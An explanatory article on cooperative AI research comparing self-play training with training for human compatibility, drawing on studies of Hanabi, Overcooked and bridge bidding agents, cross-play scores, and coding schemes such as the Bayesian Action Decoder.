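# Human compatibility and team performance in cooperative AI training: whose play should an agent learn to coordinate with?

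## Why agents trained with copies of themselves can fail with other partners

In research on cooperative artificial intelligence, human compatibility is a trained agent's ability to score well with human partners or with programs that play like humans. Team performance is the agent's score when its teammates are copies of itself. The two can differ greatly. In the card game Hanabi, agents that averaged more than 20 points out of 25 with copies of themselves have scored close to zero with equally strong partners from a separate training run. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in games with a shared score: Hanabi, the kitchen game Overcooked, and the bidding phase of bridge, in which partners describe their hidden cards using a small set of calls. In each game, the designer must decide which partners the agent should practise with.

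A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation an agent can observe. The situation normally includes everything the agent has seen and done since the game began. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more probable. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest and differ only in their information and habits. *Self-play* trains or tests an agent with copies of itself as the other players. The *self-play score*, or team score, is the average result when every player uses the same trained policy. Self-play is popular largely because it needs no human players or records of human games.

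A *convention*, such as driving on the left, is one of several workable ways to act, or to read a partner's actions, that works only if the partner shares it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition, a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. Self-play produces such regularities even when nobody designs them in. Suppose two robots must swerve to avoid each other. Robots trained together through self-play would avoid each other every time in their own tests. But *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that self-play would settle on left in some training runs and right in others, at random, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time.

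### Why self-play is safe against opponents and unsafe with partners

Self-play became known for its success in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, if self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing policy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the highest payoff one player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent equals the lowest payoff to which a perfect opponent can hold that player. This number is the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that much against any opponent, including one the agent has never met. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) notes that equilibria are also interchangeable, so two players can each take their policy from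 a different equilibrium and neither loses by it.

Common-payoff games don't guarantee that agents trained separately will play well together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each send 0 or 1, and they score 1 if the symbols match and 0 otherwise. "Always send 0" is an optimal policy for the pair, and so is "always send 1". If one training run learns the first policy and another learns the second, both runs get a perfect score in self-play, but an agent from one run scores 0 when paired with an agent from the other. Neither run contains a mistake that its programmers could fix, and the average self-play score over the two runs doesn't reveal the problem.

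A team can also settle into a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents each receive K points if they both choose 1, receive nothing if they both choose 0, and lose P points if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches to 1 alone loses P points instead of receiving nothing. Garrido-Merchán observes that the gap between this equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. An established human habit may be an equilibrium of this kind, in which case an agent that departs from it alone does worse than one that follows it, however good the alternative would be if everybody adopted it.

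*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show how an AI that expects a human to play optimally can benefit from the human's mistakes in competition but suffer from them in cooperation. In both trees, the AI chooses left or right and then the human does. In the competitive tree, the human tries to minimize the AI's payoff. The AI goes right because an optimal human would hold it to 3 there and to less on the left. The human errs, and the AI receives 7. In the cooperative tree, both want the highest payoff, so the AI goes left, where the best joint outcome is 8. The human again chooses the wrong branch, and both receive 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

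In the cooperative tree, a human mistake leads the pair to the bad branch, but a skilled player with a different convention would lead them there too. Carroll and colleagues found a loss of this sort when they tested self-play agents with people in Overcooked, though it was smaller than the loss with simulated humans.

### The choice of training partners

Write J(π, σ) for the expected total reward when one player uses policy π and the other uses policy σ. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises

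J(π, π).

The alternative is to name a distribution D over partners and maximise the average score with partners drawn from it:

E[J(π, σ)], with σ drawn from D.

When D is fixed, the partners don't change while the agent learns, so their behaviour becomes part of the environment. The task reduces to ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, and its solution is the *best response* to D. In self-play, the partner changes every time the agent does. The agent and its partner can drift together towards any convention that earns reward, because the objective has no term that favours familiar conventions over strange ones.

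The right choice of D depends on which partners the agent will work with. If it will only ever work with its own copies, J(π, π) is the right objective and strange conventions do no harm. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, treat good performance between copies as a guiding principle for any algorithm that many users will want to adopt, since those users will meet one another. If the agent will work with people, D should put its weight on human play, but nobody can write that distribution down. Designers must approximate it from recorded games, hand-written programs or a varied set of artificial partners, or look for a training method that depends less on knowing it.

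Suppose two players score 10 if both use convention A, 8 if both use convention B, and 0 if they use different conventions. If self-play finds the best joint policy, the agent learns A and scores 10 with its copies. Now suppose that a share q of the partners it will meet after training are existing copies that use A, and the rest are people who use B. The agent would average 10q by playing A and 8(1 − q) by playing B, so B is the better choice when q is below 4/9.

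| Share of partners using A | Always play A | Always play B | Match each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| 44.4% (4/9) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

That threshold assumes that the copies are already deployed and cannot change. If the designer can retrain them too, a population of agents on B scores 8 with everybody, while a population on A still averages 10q. B is then the better choice for any q below 4/5, although agents on B score 2 points less in every game between copies. So whether B is the better convention can depend on whether the designer controls one agent or all of them.

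The threshold also depends on how bad a misunderstanding is. In the case where the copies cannot change, if a mismatch scores 6 points instead of 0, the threshold falls from 4/9 to 1/3 because trying for the better convention is less risky. If a mismatch loses 100 points, the threshold rises to just under one half, so the agent should use whichever convention most of its partners use, almost regardless of which one scores more.

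The last column of the table is for an agent that can tell its partners apart and follow each one's convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on collaboration with unfamiliar partners, formally defines conventions as sets of policies that may overlap, so an adaptive policy can belong to several at once. When q is 4/9, such an agent scores about twice as much as either fixed policy. But it must observe some of its partner's play before committing to a convention, and in many games misreading even the first few moves lowers the score substantially.

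### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. Players hold five cards each in two- and three-player games and four cards otherwise. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names one colour or rank and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding or by completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three scores 0, but some earlier research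 counted the cards played before the failure, which makes its scores look better. Otherwise the game ends when all five stacks are complete, or once everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out.

The rules allow at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all the cards the team needs, so good teams make a hint carry more than its literal content. A person who hears that one card is red will often play it at once, reasoning that a teammate had no other motive for pointing it out. Fukushima and Puphal measured the effect of such reasoning in 425 games from the website hanab.live, where a community of players publishes and teaches conventions known as the H-Group system. Played cards failed about 26 percentage points less often than would be expected from the hints' literal information alone. Some of that margin may come from teammates choosing to hint at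 playable cards, but it gives an idea of how much the players communicate beyond the literal hints. Self-play agents also give hints extra meanings, but these differ from the ones people use. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark a partner's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used different colours to indicate which card to play. Methods built for self-play have achieved near-perfect scores when agents play with copies of themselves. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite an average of 24.61 points for a method from 2019.

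Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified two-player version for research. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can in the time allowed, typically 400 steps. At each step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays put or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Nothing is hidden from either player, and the difficulty lies in working out who does what and who gives way. The five original layouts make this difficult in different ways. *Cramped Room* makes collisions likely, and *Coordination Ring* requires the two cooks to circulate without blocking each other. *Asymmetric Advantages* places each cook closer to a different part of the job. In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook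 can finish a soup alone. In *Counter Circuit*, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss.

### Scores with strangers

A *cross-play score* is the average score when an agent plays with a partner it did not train with. For two-player games, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) computes it for two trained pairs by taking the first seat from one pair and the second seat from the other, then the reverse, and averaging the scores. Doing this for every combination of pairs gives a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. The difference between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score indicates how heavily the agents depend on private conventions.

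Bard and colleagues scored every pairing of eleven agents in two-player Hanabi, ten from independent runs of one learning method and one from another method, called Rainbow. Agents paired with themselves scored 20 or more. Scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves. The team also tried pairing learned agents with SmartBot, a strong hand-written program. SmartBot crashed every time because its partner made moves that its code assumed no partner would ever make. Even after simple repairs, these pairs scored zero.

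The *inter-seed cross-play* score measures how well agents from separate training runs of the same method play together when the runs differ only in their random starting point. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists these scores for Overcooked V2, a later benchmark based on the kitchen game. On one layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with their own copies and 36 with agents from other runs. On another, they averaged 145 and −81. The first layout does not force such a drop, because policies that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as program code scored 200 there with their own copies and 196 between runs.

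A low inter-seed score is strong evidence against a method, since agents that cannot work with agents from other runs of the same method are unlikely to work well with strangers. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient, and the Rainbow agents illustrate why. Separate runs of Rainbow learned nearly the same strategy, so their agents should have coordinated well with one another, yet the best of them played badly with agents from the other method. Inter-seed scores can, however, estimate how well agents would coordinate with those built by a second team of programmers using the same method. Wolski and colleagues tested this in the cooperative card game Yokai with 22 variants of the code for one training method, discarding the 11 that played poorly even with themselves. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. This is reassuring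 for one method in one game, but it is not evidence about human partners.

Two research traditions define an unfamiliar partner differently. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced one of them, *ad hoc teamwork*, with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Several passers-by run to help and must divide the work without a shared language or any idea who knows first aid. Similarly, the agent has to cooperate with its teammates as they are, including old programs that nobody can change any more. To compare two agents, the paper proposes drawing a competent team from a pool, removing a random member, letting each candidate take the empty place in turn, and adding up each candidate's team scores over many draws. The candidate may study its teammates and adjust while working with them.

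*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several car makers whose self-driving vehicles will meet on the road. The firms may agree beforehand on a learning method but not on the resulting policies, and the vehicles have no time to learn about each other when they meet. In the notation above, D then consists of the policies that other firms get from the agreed method, so a better method improves the partners along with the agent. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer has to take D as given. Many papers now also use "zero-shot coordination" for first meetings with people. Under the original definitions, though, playing with a human partner is ad hoc teamwork, because people have not agreed to a training method. Dizdarević and colleagues also classify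 it this way.

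## Bridge bidding: the same method trained for each aim

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) ran one learning algorithm twice, once to train a good partner for an existing program that bids like a person and once to train a good partner for the agent's own copies. The two runs had the same starting policy, search method and way of modelling opponents, but differed in the partner assumed during training. The researchers then scored both agents with both kinds of partner, so the results measure fairly directly how much training for one aim reduces performance on the other.

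### How partners communicate in the auction

Bridge is a card game for four players in two partnerships, North-South and East-West. Each player holds 13 cards. Everyone puts down one card at a time and the best of the four wins a trick, so the sides compete for 13 tricks. Before the play, the sides compete in an auction to name the contract, which is a target number of tricks and a trump suit, or no trumps (NT). A bid of 4♠ commits a side to winning ten tricks, six plus the number in the bid, with spades as trumps. Each bid must be higher than the one before. Players can also pass, double or redouble, which makes 38 possible calls, and the auction ends after three passes in a row. The side that made the last bid gains points if it reaches its target and loses points if it falls short.

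Bridge is zero-sum between the two sides but common-payoff between partners. High contracts earn large bonuses, so partners want to know whether their combined cards are strong enough for one. During the auction, they can legally tell each other only through their calls. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) describes three uses of a bid: suggesting a contract, informing the partner and obstructing the opponents. Human players have changed how they balance these uses. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) gives the example of an opening bid of 2♥, which used to show a very strong hand with hearts. It now shows a weak hand with long hearts, because players more often have a chance to obstruct the opponents than to use the older meaning.

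A bidding system is a set of conventions for the whole auction. One of the simplest is Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), which the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) introduced in 1987. The league's booklet describes its aim as a simple, modern method that gives two partners a solid understanding (ACBL, 1988). According to eBooksBridge's *Standard Bidding with SAYC*, the system had nearly died out by the 1990s but revived when people began to play online, where strangers needed a system they could both use immediately.

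Even this simple system contains bids that an outsider would not understand. In SAYC, an opening bid of 1NT shows a balanced hand with 15 to 17 points, where an ace counts 4, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1. If the partner replies 2♦, the reply means "I have at least five hearts" under the rules in the ACBL booklet, and the opener is supposed to bid 2♥. The 2♦ bid carries no information about diamonds. An opener who took it literally might pass, leaving the pair to play with diamonds as trumps, perhaps with very few of them.

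### WBridge5 and the unit of score

A *conventional bot* is a program, usually hand-written, that follows a published human system of play. Lockhart and colleagues used WBridge5, a bot by the French developer Yves Costel that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times, most recently in 2018. According to the ACBL report on the 2019 championship, it lost its semifinal that year to Micro Bridge, a Japanese program. WBridge5 is free to use, and most research on bidding uses it as a benchmark. In a public collection of one million deals, it bids according to SAYC.

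Bridge is usually scored in International Match Points (IMPs). Two tables play the same cards, and each team sits North-South at one table and East-West at the other, which removes most of the luck of the deal. The difference between the two results converts into 0 to 24 IMPs, roughly in proportion to its square root. Researchers regard an average advantage of 0.1 IMPs per deal as significant. Tian and colleagues put the gap between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal.

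Like most work in this area, the experiment left out the play of the cards. Instead, it used double-dummy analysis, in which a solver computes how many tricks each side would win if all four players could see every card and made no mistakes. The results are close on average to those of real expert play. But in real play, opponents can use what they learned from the auction when they play their cards, and the method removes this as one disadvantage of informative bidding.

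Lockhart and colleagues scored an agent as a partner for WBridge5 by putting it in one seat, with WBridge5 in the other three, and comparing the result with four copies of WBridge5 on the same cards. They did this for each seat and added up the differences. A positive total means the agent is a better partner to WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 is. For the team score, two copies of the agent played each deal twice against two copies of WBridge5, once from each side. Both tests count the agent's contribution from all four seats, so an agent whose skill did not depend on its partner should get roughly the same score on each.

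### Imitation, search and policy iteration

The algorithm starts with *behaviour cloning*, training a policy by supervised learning to predict the actions in recorded play. Lockhart and colleagues trained a neural network on the WBridge5 deals. It took the player's cards and the auction so far as input, and gave a probability for each of the 38 calls. On deals kept out of training, the clone predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls, but if errors were independent, it would match a sequence of ten calls only about half the time.

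A search then improves on the clone's choices. Lockhart and colleagues adapted it from a method Matthew Ginsberg devised in the 1990s for the bridge program GIB. When it is the agent's turn, the search deals the 39 unseen cards at random among the other three players. For each call already made in the auction, it calculates how likely the player in that seat would have been to make it with those cards, and keeps the deal with that probability. This removes most deals that don't fit the auction. On each remaining deal, the search tries up to four candidate calls. It completes the auction after each one by sampling calls from a policy for every player, and scores the final contract by double-dummy analysis.

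If V(a) is the total score of call a over R sampled deals, the search produces new probabilities by the rule

posterior(a) ∝ prior(a) × exp(V(a) / (t√R)),

where the prior is the agent's current policy and t is a "temperature" that sets how cautiously the agent responds to the search. Since V(a) is R times the average score, the exponent equals the average score multiplied by √R / t. More samples therefore give the search more influence. In training, R was at most 30 and t was 300. If one call averaged 50 points more than another, the search would multiply the odds in its favour by about 2.5. After training, the researchers optionally ran a larger search before each call, with R up to 1,000 and t at 100. The same 50-point advantage would then multiply the odds by several million, so the search would practically decide the matter.

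In both cases, the search considers only calls that already have a probability of at least one in 10,000 under the current policy, so the policy cannot adopt a completely new convention in one step.

In *policy iteration*, the network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the updated network becomes the prior for the next round. The two runs differ in their simulated partner. The compatible run always uses the original clone of WBridge5, π_b, while the partnership run uses the agent's own current policy. The compatible run therefore seeks the policy π with the highest J(π, π_b), and the partnership run seeks the one with the highest J(π, π). When the compatible agent tries a new meaning for a bid, the simulated partner still interprets it in the old way, so the auction goes wrong and the search gives the bid a lower value. In the partnership run, the partner can learn the new meaning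 too.

The agents differed in training length as well as in partner. Lockhart and colleagues stopped each run when its progress levelled off, after 6 network updates for the compatible agent and 16 for the partnership agent. Some of the partnership agent's advantage as a team may come from this longer training.

In both runs, the opponents used the agent's current policy. The researchers had also tried using the clone as the opponent, but the resulting policies beat the clone and not WBridge5, presumably because they exploited mistakes that only the clone makes. Using a frozen clone as the partner carries the same risk, because the agent can come to depend on errors that the real partner doesn't make. The compatible agent's results with WBridge5 suggest that any such harm was small.

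### What each aim costs

| Agent | Beside WBridge5 | As a team of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of WBridge5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Compatible, network only | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Compatible, with search before each call | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Partnership, network only | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Partnership, with search before each call | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The scores are in IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.07. With search, the partnership agent scores 0.29 more than the compatible agent when partnered with copies of itself, and 0.36 less when partnered with WBridge5. With a mix of the two kinds of partner, the partnership agent would be the better choice only if more than about 55% of its games were with copies.

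The compatible agent scores nearly as well with WBridge5 as with copies of itself, so most of its improvement must be skill that works with either partner. The partnership agent's two scores differ by 0.73, so much of what it learned is useful only with a partner that learned it too.

Searching before each call adds 0.20 for the compatible agent when its partner is WBridge5, but only 0.01 for the partnership agent. The search relies on predictions of what the partner's earlier calls reveal and how the partner will respond to the next one. The compatible agent makes these predictions with a close copy of WBridge5. The partnership agent assumes that WBridge5 bids the way it does, so it misreads the partner's cards and prepares for replies that don't come. The same search adds 0.28 when the partnership agent plays with a copy of itself, so the benefit of more computation depends on how accurately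 an agent models its partner.

The partnership agent is still a slightly better partner to WBridge5 than WBridge5 itself is, although the advantage is less than two standard errors from zero. This is perhaps surprising, because nothing in the agent's training after the first stage rewarded compatibility. Lockhart and colleagues attribute the result to the human-like start and the soft updates, which keep each new policy near the last one and so make a radically different bidding system hard to reach. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by starting the same algorithm from random play. An agent can also improve in ways that need no agreement with its partner, for example by judging better when a hand is worth another bid. Later methods replace the incidental restraint of the soft updates with an explicit penalty for moving away from human play, known as KL regularisation.

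Ginsberg noticed another problem with assuming a fixed partner. If each player assumes a cautious partner, each bids boldly to compensate, and together they bid too much. Bold bidding is correct when the partner really is cautious, but two compatible agents playing together may each be compensating for caution that the other no longer has. This could account for part of their 0.29 deficit as a team. In the partnership run, the partners become bolder together until bolder bidding stops helping.

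### Did the agents just exploit WBridge5?

Lockhart and colleagues trained their agents to beat a model descended from WBridge5, then tested them against WBridge5. The gains could therefore come from exploiting WBridge5's weaknesses as an opponent. As a partial check, they looked at the roughly one-fifth of deals in which one side never bids, whichever agents are playing. On these deals, the agents have no mistakes in their opponents' bidding to exploit. The partnership agent still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal as a team, and the compatible agent gained 0.24 as WBridge5's partner.

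This is good evidence that the agents bid better than WBridge5, but weaker evidence that the compatible agent would suit other partners. It may have adapted to WBridge5's quirks as a partner, which a person who plays SAYC may not share.

### The test with a human partner

The researchers tested the compatible agent, without the extra search, with a human partner, an expert player who was also a co-author of the paper. The expert played each of 32 deals eight times, once in every seat with each of two partners, the agent and WBridge5. WBridge5 always played the opponents. The order was random, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was their partner. The expert was told to bid SAYC as they would with an unfamiliar expert, and to ignore anything learned from earlier plays of the same cards.

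The pair with the agent did better by 0.97 IMPs per deal, with a standard error of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +2.5, so the agent could have been the worse partner. If its true advantage were 0.28 IMPs per deal, as it was with WBridge5 as its partner, it would take more than 900 deals, each played eight times, to get a result two standard errors above zero at the same level of noise. The partnership agent did not take part, so the experiment does not show how much compatibility with WBridge5 helps a human partner.

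The expert's notes on the hands are more informative than the score. The agent kept to SAYC, and its differences from WBridge5 were matters of judgement. It was a little more aggressive when both sides were bidding, as modern experts are, and it preferred short, direct auctions, which leave less room for partners to understand a bid differently. That preference is desirable in an agent that has to cooperate with strangers, although one expert's impression is weak evidence that the agent has it.

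The instruction to treat the program as an unfamiliar person also excluded learning the program's habits, which people do in practice. Jessy (2026), in *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*, reports on an online event with 2,066 players and robots at the table. The winner said their results improved only after they changed their approach, because robots call for different strategies in both bidding and play.

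A larger limitation is that the method needs records of players who all use the same conventions. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that their agent learned to cooperate with one policy, and that the approach doesn't directly apply to a group of people with varied habits. If half the records came from players who bid 2♥ to show a strong hand and half from players who bid it to show a weak one, a clone would learn a mixture that matches neither. The researchers also point out that small communities with their own conventions may have neither a program nor enough records to learn from.

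### Bidding systems learned without human play

Other researchers cared only about the team score and saw no reason to start from a human system. In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Yeh and Lin were among the first to train an agent this way with deep reinforcement learning. They observed that people need systems simple enough to memorise, but computers don't. Their agent bid in a simplified auction where the opponents always passed. In *Simple Is Better* (2020), Gong, Jiang and Tian trained an agent for the full auction by self-play alone. The agent beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 games and with a standard error of 0.27.

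The same three researchers then tried to address a weakness of self-play, which usually improves one player's choices at a time. Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which one player sees a number and sends a series of binary signals, and the partner has to guess the number. In training, a pair may agree on codes for some of the numbers and then get stuck in a poor equilibrium, because a new signal is useless until the partner knows what it means. With seven signals and 128 possible numbers, players trained by ordinary self-play guessed right only 2% of the time.

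Their method, Joint Policy Search, changes both partners' choices together. To do this efficiently, it needs to know how much a joint change is worth without replaying the whole game. Let h be a complete state of the game, including the hidden cards, and v(h) the expected score from there under the old policies. If σ′(a) is the new probability of action a at that point and ha the state that follows, the contribution of h to the change in the team's score is

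ρ(h) = π′(h) × [Σ σ′(a) v(ha) − v(h)], summed over the actions a.

The term in brackets is the gain from choosing differently at h if everyone then continued as before. The factor π′(h) is the probability of reaching h under the new policies, so it accounts for the partner's changes earlier in the game. The bracket is zero where a policy stays the same, so the total change is the sum of ρ(h) over only the situations where somebody's policy has changed. In small, purely cooperative games, a search that uses this sum can never make the team worse, and it solved the signalling game perfectly when it started from another algorithm's partial solutions.

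Bridge is too large for an exact calculation, so the guarantee no longer holds. Tian and colleagues instead paused a small share of training games and sampled combinations of a player's call, an opponent's reply and the partner's next call. After 14 days of training, the agent beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. The self-play agent it started from had beaten WBridge5 by 0.29 IMPs per deal.

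The agent had also worked out its own bidding system. Tian and colleagues compared what its opening bids show with SAYC:

| Opening bid | Joint Policy Search agent | SAYC |
|---|---|---|
| 1♥ | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts | 12 or more points, at least 5 hearts |
| 1NT | 12–17 points, balanced | 15–17 points, balanced |
| 2♣ | 6–13 points, at least 5 clubs | 22 or more points |
| 2♥ | 8–15 points, at least 5 hearts | 5–11 points, at least 6 hearts |

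The agent's 1NT would probably cause a SAYC player only occasional trouble, but its 2♣ would be a disaster. The partner would expect at least 22 of the deck's 40 points and keep bidding towards a high contract when the agent held perhaps 8. Tian and colleagues did not test the agent as a partner for WBridge5, but the table leaves little doubt that the pair would do badly. They suggest that such systems might help people move away from a convention that is worse than it needs to be.

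So far, though, the invented systems have not scored higher than the ones that grew out of human bidding. Lockhart and colleagues' partnership agent reached 0.85. The comparison is loose because the margins of error are wide and the two groups used different scoring conditions, but it shows no sign that starting from SAYC limited the team's performance.

### Disclosure

Another reason to be careful with the scores that invented bidding systems achieve is that the rules of bridge do not allow secret agreements. Law 40 of duplicate bridge (*Partnership Understandings*, in the text on the Polish federation PZBS's website) requires each partnership to make its understandings available to its opponents, including any that the partners never discussed but picked up from experience. The authorities may ban any agreement that many players in a tournament would not readily understand, and opponents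 harmed by a pair's failure to disclose are entitled to an adjusted score.

Two copies of a network share a very thorough implicit understanding of their bids, and WBridge5 receives no explanation of it. When the Joint Policy Search agent opens 1♥ with 5 points, opponents that assume at least 12 may miss a good contract of their own. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Lockhart and colleagues also ignored the disclosure rules, but argue that their agents had less to gain from confusion because they stayed close to a system that WBridge5 can interpret.

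The law wouldn't forbid a machine-made bidding system that its developers had fully described. Writing that description would be hard, because a network's agreements exist only in its weights and a list of opening bids covers just the first step of an auction. Some partnerships between human experts already have hundreds of pages of notes on their systems.

### Bidding agents since 2020

Later work has mostly pursued the team score. In *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also began with supervised learning, continued with self-play and added a search before each call, using a separate network to predict the other players' cards. Their agent beat WBridge5 by 0.98 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals. They trained it on a single machine, whereas earlier projects had used thousands of virtual machines.

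Kita and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, reached 1.24 with a simple combination of existing methods. They found the imitation stage essential and could not reproduce the *Simple Is Better* result, in which an agent learned without it. So in bridge, human-like play seems to be a useful starting point even for a designer not interested in human partners. Kita and colleagues did not test their agent as a partner to WBridge5 or a person, so it is unknown how much of the initial bidding system remained after later training.

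The agents in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) combine search with bidding rules from program code written by a language model. In one of five runs, the rules rewarded suit bids without any upper limit, so the pair bid up to contracts for all 13 tricks, which it could not make. With search added to these rules, the agent won 77.5% to 85% of its games against the version without search, but it still lost more than 5,000 points per deal against WBridge5. Ginsberg had described a similar problem in the 1990s. If the rules contain a foolish response to some rare bid, a search that uses them to predict opponents' bids will keep making that rare bid, even though real opponents don't respond that way.

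## Training with copies of itself for the highest team score

In bridge, opponents have a right to know what a pair's bids mean. Hanabi has no opponents, so a private convention harms nobody as long as every player shares it. A designer can count on that with self-driving cars from a single company or robots that work as a team in a factory, two practical settings named in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019). The same is true of a large team of software agents if one developer runs them all on the same model. Limiting such agents to conventions that people understand cannot raise their best possible score and may lower it, although human play can still be a useful starting point for training, as it was in bridge.

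### How much a private code can carry

A puzzle about hats shows how much players can gain by agreeing on a code. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. Random guesses would be right 2.5 times on average. But the players can agree beforehand that the first person will say "blue" if the other four are wearing an odd number of blue hats, and "red" otherwise. Each of those four can then work out their own colour by counting the blue hats on the other three. Only the first person's answer is left to chance, so the average rises to 4.5.

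Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, adapted this trick to five-player Hanabi. In the simpler of their two strategies, a fixed list of priorities determines a recommended action for each hand, and each action has a number from 0 to 7. Numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding one of those cards, in the same order. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands, divides by 8 and takes the remainder. If the remainder is 0 to 3, the player gives a rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left. If it is 4 to 7, the player gives a colour hint to one of those players, in the same order. The choice of rank or colour makes no difference.

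Suppose the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. They add up to 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. Each listener subtracts the three numbers they can see from 6, adding 8 if the result is negative:

| Player on the left | Numbers they see | Their own number | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 0, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play first card |
| Second | 0, 0, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard first card |
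| Third | 0, 4, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play first card |
| Fourth | 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play third card |

A single hint gives each of the four listeners a separate instruction. A person who didn't know the code would probably misunderstand the hint. If it was "these two cards are red", a person in the third seat might play a red card, and a person in any other seat would assume the hint was for somebody else.

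Recommendations can go out of date, for example when two players both hold a red 2 and the code tells both to play it. So if someone else has played a card since a recommendation was given, players follow it only if the team has made fewer than two errors. In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points. The teams often made two errors but never a third, which would have ended the game.

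The second strategy uses the eight numbers to identify cards instead of recommending actions. Each hint covers the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, given what everybody knows. The players sort the card's possible identities into eight groups by a fixed rule, and the card's owner learns from the number which group contains it. If 16 identities remain and three of them are useless to the team, those three form one group, six others get a group each, and the last seven share one. A second hint about a useful card always identifies it. This strategy averaged 24.68 points, with a perfect score in 76% of games. Simulated players who followed the same rules but cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87, so the code makes up for nearly all of the disadvantage of not seeing one's own cards.

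### How learned agents develop a code

An agent that learns by trial and error has to find its own code, which poses a difficulty that Cox and colleagues did not face. The agent must try unusual actions to discover better ones, but its partner can't tell these experiments from meaningful signals.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, from Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this by experimenting with whole plans. On each turn, the algorithm uses only public information to choose a plan, which assigns an action to every set of cards that the acting player might see. All the agents know the plan, because they compute it from the same information with the same random seed. The acting player looks at the partner's cards and takes the action that the plan assigns to them. Let B(f) be the public probability that the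 hidden cards are f. After seeing the action, everyone updates it by the rule

new B(f) ∝ B(f) if the plan assigns the observed action to f, and 0 otherwise.

The agents can interpret an action correctly even when the plan behind it is new, so they can try out a code together. Hanabi has too many possible hands for an exact update, so the method approximates the update by sampling hands and keeping separate probabilities for each card.

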